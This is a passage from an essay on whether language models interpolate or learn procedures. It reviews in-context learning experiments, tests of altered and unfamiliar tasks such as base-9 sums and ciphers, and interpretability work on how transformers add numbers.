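With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the blend, doing well on functions from training and badly on new ones. With more functions it moved towards ridge regression, crossing a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Training on more examples of each function made the model more like the blend below that threshold and more like ridge regression above it.

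The change is surprising because the blend is the best possible strategy for the training data. Above the threshold, the model did slightly worse in training than it could have by memorising the functions, but much better on functions it had not been trained on. Larger models needed more functions before they switched, perhaps because they have more capacity to memorise. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, lowered the threshold.

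These results count against blending, but the new functions came from the same bell curve as the training functions. With eight weights and many thousands of training functions, most new functions probably lay inside the convex hull of the old ones. By the hull definition, the model was interpolating, even though it used a general procedure.

### Failures outside the mixture

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on several families of functions at once. They trained one model on linear functions of 20 inputs, half of which used all the inputs and half only two. The model identified the family from the examples in a prompt and did almost as well as a model trained on that family alone. When a function used about four inputs, the model's predictions fell between those of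 the two specialised models, as a blend of the two would.

That success did not extend to families of functions that differed more from each other. A model trained on straight lines and on waves could continue either one. Given the weighted sum of a line and a wave, it made reasonable predictions if one part was much larger, but erratic ones if both parts were significant. It also failed on waves much faster or slower than almost all those in training. Chollet's interpolative database should be able to supply a midpoint between two stored functions, so the failure on sums fits retrieval better than blending. It also shows that the model had not learned a general method for fitting curves.

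The combined results suggest that a model can retrieve a family of functions and then fit a new member of it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a similar pattern in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* Their GPT-2 model struggled with functions unlike those in training, and behaved as if it chose a type of function it knew and adjusted it to the examples. In their tests, the ability to learn made-up labels from a prompt, a popular piece of evidence for new learning, appeared only when the test otherwise resembled training.

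### Beyond the training tasks

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied both the number of training functions and how much they differed. Each function's ten weights can be pictured as an arrow from the centre of a globe to its surface. The training functions came only from a cap around the north pole. A cap extending 90° from the pole covers the northern hemisphere, and one of 180° covers the whole globe.

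With caps smaller than about 120°, the transformers did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps they did about equally well everywhere, even 175° from the north pole, where there were no training functions. Blending can't explain this, because the best estimate that assumes every function comes from the cap can do no better than the training function closest to the target, and the transformers did better. Their results were close to those of least squares.

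The threshold was the same whether the model had two layers or ten. It rose to about 135° with noisy answers, and similar thresholds appeared in a classification task and for small nonlinear functions. The number of training functions also mattered. Across 480 models, those trained on few functions memorised them, those trained on many functions from a small cap learned to handle that cap, and only those trained on many functions from a large cap could handle the whole globe. However, when a prompt contained few examples, models trained on small caps did better than least squares on functions from their own cap.

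The globe makes the untrained region look larger than it is. In ten dimensions, most directions lie near the equator, so a 120° cap contains about 94% of them, and the model had to extend its method only to the other 6%. Near-complete coverage isn't the whole explanation, though, because Goddard and colleagues found the threshold at about the same angle in three dimensions, where the cap contains 75% of directions. The models still needed training on a wide range of directions before they could generalize beyond that range.

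Transformers also need training functions that cover every dimension. Goddard and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on test functions at right angles to all the training functions. Functions are at right angles in this way if, for example, the test function depends only on the last input number and none of the training functions depend on it. The failure closely resembles that of Marcus's networks, which had no training examples with a last digit of 1 and could not copy one.

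### A stored procedure for learning

Chollet could accept all of this and say that least squares is itself a vector program, which the prompt retrieves and which takes the examples as inputs. That description is fair, but it changes his third claim. The weights of a new function are not in the model before the prompt arrives, but the model has them, or something equivalent, after processing the examples. It has therefore learned something from the examples, even though it already had the method for learning.

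The distinction also affects which new tasks we should expect a language model to handle. A model that stores only fixed functions would fail on any task that doesn't closely resemble one from training. A model that also stores learning procedures could handle new tasks of a familiar type but would fail on new types, as the small transformers did with a line added to a wave.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Web text surely contains more than 32,768 tasks, but large models also have more capacity to memorise, and in the small models more capacity raised the threshold. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat their test with numbers turned into tokens, as in a language model, but could not get the model to learn the task. It is also unclear how to define the distance between two text tasks, or the midpoint between them.

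## Familiar problems and altered versions of them

The distance between two tasks written in words is hard to measure, but researchers can count how often each one appears on the web. That is enough to test Chollet's fourth claim, that a model's success depends on a problem's familiarity and not its complexity. In most of the tests, the experimenter takes a problem that models solve well and makes it less usual without changing the steps of the solution. Accuracy should hardly change if the model has learned the steps, but should fall if it relies on having seen similar problems. Chollet predicts that accuracy will collapse, since *Deep Learning with Python* describes a language model as "helpless" on a problem with no direct equivalent in its training data.

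Most of the scores below come from 2023 and 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. They are more useful as evidence of whether performance depends on familiarity a little, a lot or entirely.

### Known tasks with altered rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tasks of this kind in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They treated each task as a function of an input and a set of background conditions, and changed only the conditions. In the addition task, the condition is the number base. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, one starts with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or nine plus three, so one writes 3 and carries 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. In base 10 it would be 62. The procedure is the same in both bases, except that one carries at nine instead of ten.

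A model might also fail because it ignored the instruction about the base. To check this, the researchers asked an easier question, which number comes after a given one. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 90% of these right in base 9. The table shows its accuracy on the sums when told to think step by step.

| Sums | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
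| Three digits | 57% | 32% | 87% | 24% | 33% |
| Four digits | 24% | 15% | 83% | 9% | 9% |
| Two digits, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88% | 99.9% | 87% | 89% |

Familiarity clearly mattered. GPT-4 did better on two-digit sums in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but less common.

Complexity mattered too, since accuracy fell in every base as the sums got longer. Chollet could reply that longer sums are also less familiar. That reply works less well for SET, a card game in which players look for three cards that match by certain rules, because the game is equally well known however many of the three cards are missing. Under the normal rules, GPT-4 found one missing card 100% of the time, two missing cards 24% of the time and all three 15% of the time. So the claim that success has "nothing to do with problem complexity" is too strong.

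"Helpless" is also too strong for base 9. GPT-4 got 39% of the sums right without any examples, while guessing would almost never give the right answer. With 16 worked examples, it got 88% right. There are 5,184 possible pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so 16 answers are far too few to work out the rest by similarity, and GPT-4 must have picked up something of the method from the examples.

GPT-4 did less well on other tasks. It could tell whether a chess opening was legal 88% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the knights and bishops had swapped starting places, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy at working out what a Python program does fell from 74% to 25% when list positions were numbered from 1 instead of 0. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. They also admit that some altered tasks may be slightly harder in themselves. For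 example, sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol.

### False premises and human errors

In one of the 11 tasks, the models had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises. When the researchers rewrote the premises to contradict common sense, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99% to 83%. The models also did better on the original problems when the correct answer matched their judgment of whether the conclusion was true.

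People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call a content effect. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid, since cats also need water and aren't flowers. A 2022 paper by Dasgupta and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues cite, reports that language models show human-like content effects. A drop in accuracy on strange content therefore can't by itself show that a model isn't reasoning, because people can reason and show a similar drop.

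The size of the drop might still differ between people and models, and Wu and colleagues did not measure it in people. They suggest that people might do worse on altered tasks under time pressure but would adapt if they had long enough to think. That seems right for base 9, which most people would get wrong at first but could learn in an afternoon. The fair comparison is therefore with a model that can work through the problem before answering.

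### Likely and unlikely answers

Changing the rules of a task may change its difficulty, but researchers can instead keep the rules and vary how likely the correct answer is. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) did this with a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Well" becomes "Jryy". Decoding an unlikely sentence takes the same steps as decoding a likely one. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most likely sentences and 13% of the least likely. When reversing a list of words, it was 97% accurate if the result was a likely sentence and 53% accurate if it was not.

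The likelihood of the input mattered less. GPT-4 put 21% of likely sentences into the cipher correctly, compared with 11% of unlikely ones.

The researchers had predicted these effects from the models' training. A system trained mostly to predict likely text should lean towards likely text, even when a task has only one right answer. GPT-4's mistakes fit this prediction. Given a Pig Latin sentence whose English version began "yet with rust", it wrote "yet with trust".

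A little probability theory shows how such a mistake can arise in a system that really is decoding:

p(answer | coded text) ∝ p(coded text | answer) × p(answer)

Suppose the decoding favours "rust" over "trust" by 4 to 1, but "trust" is 20 times as likely in ordinary text. Multiplying the two makes "trust" the more likely answer by 5 to 1. If the decoding were exact, the coded text would rule out "trust", however common the word is. On this account, an effect of output probability is a sign that the model has a decoding procedure but an unreliable one.

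McCoy and colleagues also compared common tasks with rare ones that are no more complicated. These are GPT-4's scores.

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a cipher with a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
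| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 39% | Translate into an invented variant of it | 13% |

The formula in the third row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the web has many examples of it. Julius Caesar used a cipher with a shift of 3.

GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, and the two orders are mentioned about equally often in web text. So reversing an order isn't hard in general, but GPT-4 had trouble with reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often than alphabetical order. But frequency doesn't explain every result. A shift of 13 is by far the most common cipher in the web text that the researchers examined, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3.

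GPT-4's 2% score on a shift of 2 is the best evidence for Chollet's description "helpless". A program that can shift by 1 and by 3 should be able to shift by 2. Either GPT-4 had learned each common shift separately, or it had a general method that was too unreliable to use without familiar examples.

### Familiar questions with a different answer

Familiarity with a problem can also lead a model to answer an altered version wrongly. According to Chollet's textbook, in the months after its release ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. That is the right answer to a trick question about one kilo of each, which appears many times on the web.

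The same criticism appears in the textbook's discussion of the Monty Hall problem. In the standard version, a car is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and a host who knows where the car is opens a different one with no car behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three. In an altered version, the host has forgotten where the car is and opens one of the other two doors at random, and there happens to be no car behind it. The probability that the contestant picked the car and the host opened an empty door is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The probability that the contestant picked wrongly and the host opened an empty door is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The two cases are equally likely, so switching makes no difference. Someone who has memorised "always switch" gets this version wrong, and according to the textbook, language models make the same kind of mistake with altered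 versions in general.

The third example is a riddle. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reports a "dramatic breakdown" on this question in the best models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Control problems of a similar form ruled out trouble with reading the sentences or the numbers as the cause. Chollet adds that models usually succeed with the values most common online, such as three brothers and two sisters, and fail with others.

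These examples complicate the claim that models do better on more familiar problems. The model gets the steel question wrong because the question looks so familiar. A version of the claim based on similarity explains this error well, since the model gives the answer to the closest known question, which has a different answer.

Single riddles become less useful as evidence over time, though. Chollet says that developers patched these prompts, partly through the work of more than 25,000 people who review failures and write better answers. He also says that models still fail when the patched prompts are changed slightly. If so, the useful test is a new alteration that nobody could have patched. Otherwise, a defender of the view can attribute any success to patching.

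### School problems with new numbers

Templates make it easy to produce new versions of a problem. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. It filled in the blanks 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each, and ran 25 models on them.

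Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best test than on its worst, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher. The researchers took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, since the steps never changed. But scores on tests of 100 questions vary by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 tests will typically be about 18 points apart. The gap shows that the models made mistakes on some numbers and not on others, but not that the mistakes came from matching remembered problems.

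For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was towards the high end of the scores on the new versions. One explanation is that the originals had leaked into the training data. The drop from the original questions to the new versions was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. Adding clauses to a question lowered it further, which is another sign that complexity matters.

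Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dispute the statistics behind this. They ran 20 of the open models again and fitted the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + βv

to each model's answers. Here p is the probability of a correct answer, a is the difficulty of the template, and v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The value of β differed reliably from zero in only 8 of the 20 models, even before allowing for the fact that testing 20 models gives 20 chances of a false alarm.

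They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. To correct for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. A question with the numbers 5, 20 and 300 gets 0.70 + 1.30 + 2.48 = 4.48. When they included this sum in the formula, β was no longer reliable in four of the eight models.

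The eight models also failed in different ways. For Phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the calculations, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. For Gemma 2B, the drop disappeared when the prompt listed the given quantities and the target under separate headings. There were only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, for which the researchers found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

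This weakens the original conclusion but doesn't reverse it. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Larger numbers are also rarer in text, so some of what Długosz and colleagues attribute to arithmetic may be due to familiarity.

The most striking result in *GSM-Symbolic*, which their criticism doesn't cover, came from adding a sentence that sounds relevant but isn't. For example, a model might be told that Ann picked 12 apples on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, and that five of Tuesday's apples were small, then be asked how many she has. The right answer is still 32, but the model might subtract the five. Such sentences lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and showing the models several examples with irrelevant information did not fix this. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models had been trained on problems in which every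 detail is needed. A schoolchild used to such textbook problems might also subtract the five, so the mistake may come from applying a sensible habit in the wrong place.

### Changes of wording

Small changes to the prompt can affect a model's score, as small changes to the numbers can. Długosz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues, which found that changing only the format of a prompt can change a model's score greatly. In Długosz and colleagues' own tests, eight models showed a reliable drop, but for five of them the drop disappeared under each of four other prompt formats. For one of the five, Llama 3 8B, this was partly because the new wordings lowered accuracy sharply and often produced empty answers. Wu and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step", a phrase meant to help, lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 on ordinary two-digit sums from 99% to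 82%.

*Deep Learning with Python* explains this sensitivity with the database picture, in which a prompt is an address, but the picture explains small differences better than large ones. If nearby addresses hold similar programs, a minor rewording should have a small effect, yet the same chapter says that it can severely damage performance. The stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found in hidden states could explain both cases. Most rewordings would stay inside a region and change little, while a few would cross a boundary and change a lot. Prompts could still be treated as addresses, but nearby addresses would not always hold similar programs.

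### Later models

Reasoning models change the results considerably. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. GPT-4 had scored 3% on joining the second letters of words, while o1-preview scored 99.9%, compared with 100% for first letters. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks they tried.

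The difference returned when the tasks got harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so the first letter didn't help, o1-preview was clearly better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. On the shift cipher, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the sentences were unlikely. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

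OpenAI hides o1-preview's intermediate work but reports how many tokens it contains. The model used far more tokens for a rare cipher than for a common one, and more for second letters than for first letters, although its accuracy was almost the same. So unfamiliarity sometimes made the model work longer instead of making it less accurate, which is close to what Wu and colleagues expect of people with enough time to think. However, the original tests had been public for a year, and o1-preview may have trained on similar ones.

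There is less evidence on newer models. *TEMPER* (2026) compares ordinary problems with emotionally worded versions. On GSM8K, the emotional wording significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of the 14 open models. GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 lost only 1% to 3%, which was not statistically significant. These models got more than 94% of the original problems right and were tested on only 200 to 400 of them. A drop of 2 points on 300 problems is six questions, too few to distinguish a small real effect from none. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, often decoded names wrongly under two of its ciphers. This is consistent with an effect of output probability, since names are hard to guess from the rest of a sentence, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

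*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) argues that a model's written-out reasoning approximates reasoning it saw in training, and works only as far as the new question resembles those it was trained on. The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial tasks, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The reasoning broke down when they changed the task, the length of the problem or its format. This is a cleaner test than any on a commercial model, but it may exaggerate the weakness, because a large model's training is far more varied than an artificial task. In Goddard and colleagues' experiments, small transformers trained on a narrow range of functions also failed outside that range, but they succeeded on unfamiliar functions once the training range was wide enough.

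Overall, models usually become less accurate as a task gets rarer, but they seldom fail completely. The size of the drop depends on the model, the task and the room for intermediate work. A few scores from 2023 do look like complete failure, but the failure on second letters disappeared within about a year. Chollet can fairly credit test-time adaptation for that improvement, but the sentence about familiarity in his textbook makes no exception for reasoning models.

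### What could cause the errors

Interpolation explains the failures because a model that interpolates has no rule to use when nearby known cases don't supply the right answer. The known case nearest to the steel and feathers question has an answer that is wrong for the altered version, and a cipher shift of 2 has too few known cases nearby.

A second possibility is that the model does have a rule, which competes with a memorised answer. Suppose the rule adds 2 to the score of "steel" and the memory of the trick question adds 3 to the score of "the same". Under the formula that turns scores into probabilities, "steel" gets

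e² / (e² + e³) = 7.4 / (7.4 + 20.1), or about 27%.

If the question mentions copper wire and rice instead, and the memory adds nothing, "copper wire" replaces "steel" as the answer and has a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%. The rule is equally strong in both cases. A model without a rule should do badly on copper wire and rice too, unless it has seen many similar weight comparisons. Worked examples or a longer chain of steps could also strengthen the rule until it has more influence than the memory, which would fit GPT-4's improvement in base 9.

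The third is the unreliable procedure described above, in which the model carries out the right steps with some noise and fills the gaps with likely text. This explains the cipher results better than a competing memory does, because most of the sentences were probably not memorised. McCoy and colleagues suggest that likely text could influence each step as a reasoning model writes it, or could influence the choice between several possible chains of reasoning, favouring the one with the more plausible answer.

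These explanations can all be true of the same model on different problems. They are hard to tell apart using accuracy alone, because each predicts more mistakes on unusual questions. Researchers can distinguish them better by finding the computation inside the model, as they have done for addition.

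## How language models add numbers

Addition is Chollet's main example of a procedure that models approximate but never learn. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he argues that even a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums written as digits, such as 4357 + 8936, estimates each answer by interpolating between sums in its training data. He makes the same argument about leading language models working without a calculator, and puts their accuracy at about 70%.

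The book gives no source for its 70% figure and doesn't say which models or what length of number it refers to. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three small open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, released in 2021, got 80.5% right, Pythia 6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 98% on two-digit sums and 83% on four-digit ones. So 70% is too low for short sums, even for small models, though it may be fair for longer ones. Today's leading models probably do better than these.

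High accuracy on short sums would not refute Chollet, because a model could have seen most of the 10,000 sums in training. Addition is also unusually well suited to blending remembered answers. Someone who remembers that 36 + 58 = 94 and 36 + 60 = 96 can average the two answers to get 95 for 36 + 59. But blending the same answers as tokens would give "94" and "96" a probability of one half each and "95" a probability of zero.

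### Addition on a clock

The clearest evidence of how a model adds comes from a small transformer that only does modular addition, which works like a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because the count restarts after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

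Each number entered the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 is closer to 6 than to 90. Copying the answer of the most similar training pair would usually fail, because the pairs most like (3, 5), such as (3, 8) or (60, 5), share only one of its numbers and so have a different sum. The reversed pair (5, 3) has the right sum, but each pair had only a 30% chance of being in the training data.

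The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs left out of training. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden late generalisation grokking.

From the network's weights and internal activity, Nanda and colleagues worked out that it adds by rotation:

1. It places each number a on a circle by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. Each whole number k gives a different circle.
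2. It combines the two numbers using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over several circles.

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens only when c is the right answer.

A clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, is small enough to work through by hand. On this clock 3 + 5 = 1, because 8 is one more than 7. The table shows cos(2πk(3 + 5 − c)/7) for each possible answer c.

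| Circle | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 or 6 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 or 5 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 or 4 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum over k = 1 to 6 | −1 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each circle gives the right answer a score of 1 but also gives two wrong answers a score of 0.62. These wrong answers differ from one circle to another, so adding the scores for all six values of k gives a total of 6 for the right answer and −1 for every other answer.

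The trained network used only five of the 56 circles available to it, those with frequency k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers just above and below it score about −2, so the network does not score an answer that is off by one as nearly right. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

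Their measurements also showed that grokking is less sudden than it looks. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the rotation method while its test accuracy was still low. Test accuracy jumped only in a third phase, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering. Without weight decay or something similar, the network did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, a 2023 paper, attributes the change to competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Memorising requires larger weights with every extra training pair, while a general method doesn't, so a penalty on large weights eventually favours the general method.

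*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures also grokked, and that it combined periodic features using the same trigonometric identities.

Chollet's example is ordinary addition of numbers with several digits. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer trained on such sums worked on the digits in parallel and used different methods for different positions, but still had a high error on one rare kind of sum. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, reported a transformer whose whole addition procedure they had verified, including rare cases, with no known failures. This contradicts Chollet's prediction that a transformer trained on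 sums will keep making mistakes. But they built the model specifically to meet this standard, so the result is little evidence of what a model learns from web text.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for something like the clock method in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three models trained on general text. They found that the hidden state for a number a is close to a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. If there were only one value of T, this combination would trace a helix as a increases, circling while moving steadily forwards like the thread of a screw. Because there are four, it goes round four circles at once.

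The periods suit decimal numbers. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the one with T = 10 keeps track of the last digit. Here is how rotation would add 36 and 59:

| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less whole turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| T = 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
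| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The last circle would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. If noise made 95 look like 94 or 96, the other circles could correct the mistake. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles for this reason. They compare adding along a straight line to using a slide rule, which is less precise than working with digits.

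"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's hidden state with one calculated from the helix's nine quantities for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the right number's actual hidden state. A hidden state calculated from a nine-term polynomial raised the score by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the hidden state did about as much damage as removing the whole hidden state.

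In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build a new helix for a + b, and later layers turn that helix into a score for each possible answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helices for a and b and the helix for a + b, but could not isolate how the model computes the third from the first two. They think it uses the trigonometric identities. The helix for a + b had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, so Llama may combine rotation with other methods.

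### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and reached a conclusion that sounds quite different. They found that many individual neurons, the units of the feed-forward networks, respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond, for example, when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics.

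Several heuristics together can give an answer that no single one gives. For 226 − 68, one neuron might add 2 to the score of every number from 150 to 180, another might add 2 to every number from 140 to 165, and a third might add 2 to every number ending in 8. The right answer, 158, would get 6 points, and all other numbers, including 148, 157 and 168, would get at most 4.

About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for most of Llama 3 8B's performance on a given operation. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to a heuristic they had defined. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to from 95% to an average of 66%. Accuracy didn't fall further, partly because other heuristics still contributed to the right answer. It fell much further when they switched off neurons from several heuristics relevant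 to a particular sum.

The model's mistakes fit this explanation too. It had enough relevant heuristics for the sums it got wrong, but on average they gave the right answer slightly less support than in the sums it got right. A procedure that combines many imperfect heuristics will usually work and occasionally fail, which is how Chollet says models behave.

In copies of Pythia saved at different stages of training, the heuristics accumulated gradually, with no sign of grokking. They already accounted for most of the correct answers in the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

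The helix and the heuristics may be two descriptions of the same calculation. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be using the circle with T = 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the most important neurons in GPT-J receive inputs that rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced these inputs with values from a formula based on the helix, the model kept about 75% of its performance with the real inputs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. The helix also explains less about some other operations, such as multiplying by 1.5, so a wider mixture of rules may better describe arithmetic as a whole.

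### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes another mixture of exact and approximate methods, which Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit. In the researchers' detailed analysis, the first path produces the estimate "near 92". The second uses what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

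When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence about whether it interpolates.

The component that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. The journal's volumes are numbered by year, starting from 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this component with the one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The original component was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to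 predict the end time of an observation that started at minute 6. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted minute 45.

Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, describes similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It seems to use the same addition component for several such tasks.

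*Circuit Tracing*, the paper that introduces Anthropic's method, describes tracing the calculation through a replacement model, in which simpler components imitate parts of the original. Anthropic says that these traces capture only a fraction of what the model computes, and that some of what they show may come from the tools. The changed date for the journal is stronger evidence, because altering the component altered the prediction.

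### Is rotation a kind of interpolation?

Rotation is smooth, and a helix is the kind of curve on which Chollet expects models to interpolate. When Kantamneni and Tegmark left some numbers out of the data used to fit the helix, those numbers still fell in the right places along it. Gray mentions the objection that learned trigonometry can't be distinguished from smooth interpolation, and chose a different task partly to avoid it. By contrast, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the modular network's method as an algorithm that represents numbers as rotations and then combines the rotations.

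Both descriptions can be right, because they use "interpolation" in different senses. The modular network works with positions on smooth curves, but it doesn't blend the sums of similar pairs, since the pairs that look most similar in the input have the wrong sums. Two pairs could instead count as similar if their angles add up to the same total, but as with the slope problems, that measure of similarity already uses the addition rule.

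This undermines Chollet's argument that continuous transformations are a poor fit for discrete steps such as carrying. Rotation is continuous, but adding 9 to 6 by rotating around the circle with T = 10 passes the top and ends at 5, which gives the last digit without a separate carrying step. The model then outputs the highest-scoring answer, so errors too small to change which answer scores highest have no effect. A continuous calculation can therefore give exact answers for a range of numbers.

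His view is better supported for language models trained on general text. The models in these studies do not use the school algorithm, and most of them make mistakes that it would avoid. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that all three models they studied had more trouble with larger numbers. But the models do more than blend remembered sums. A model can get the last digit from a table of one-digit sums, which has only 100 entries. If it combines that digit with an estimate of the answer's size, it can answer thousands of sums it has never seen. The estimate may well involve interpolation, but combining it with an exact last digit is a simple procedure.

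### Longer numbers

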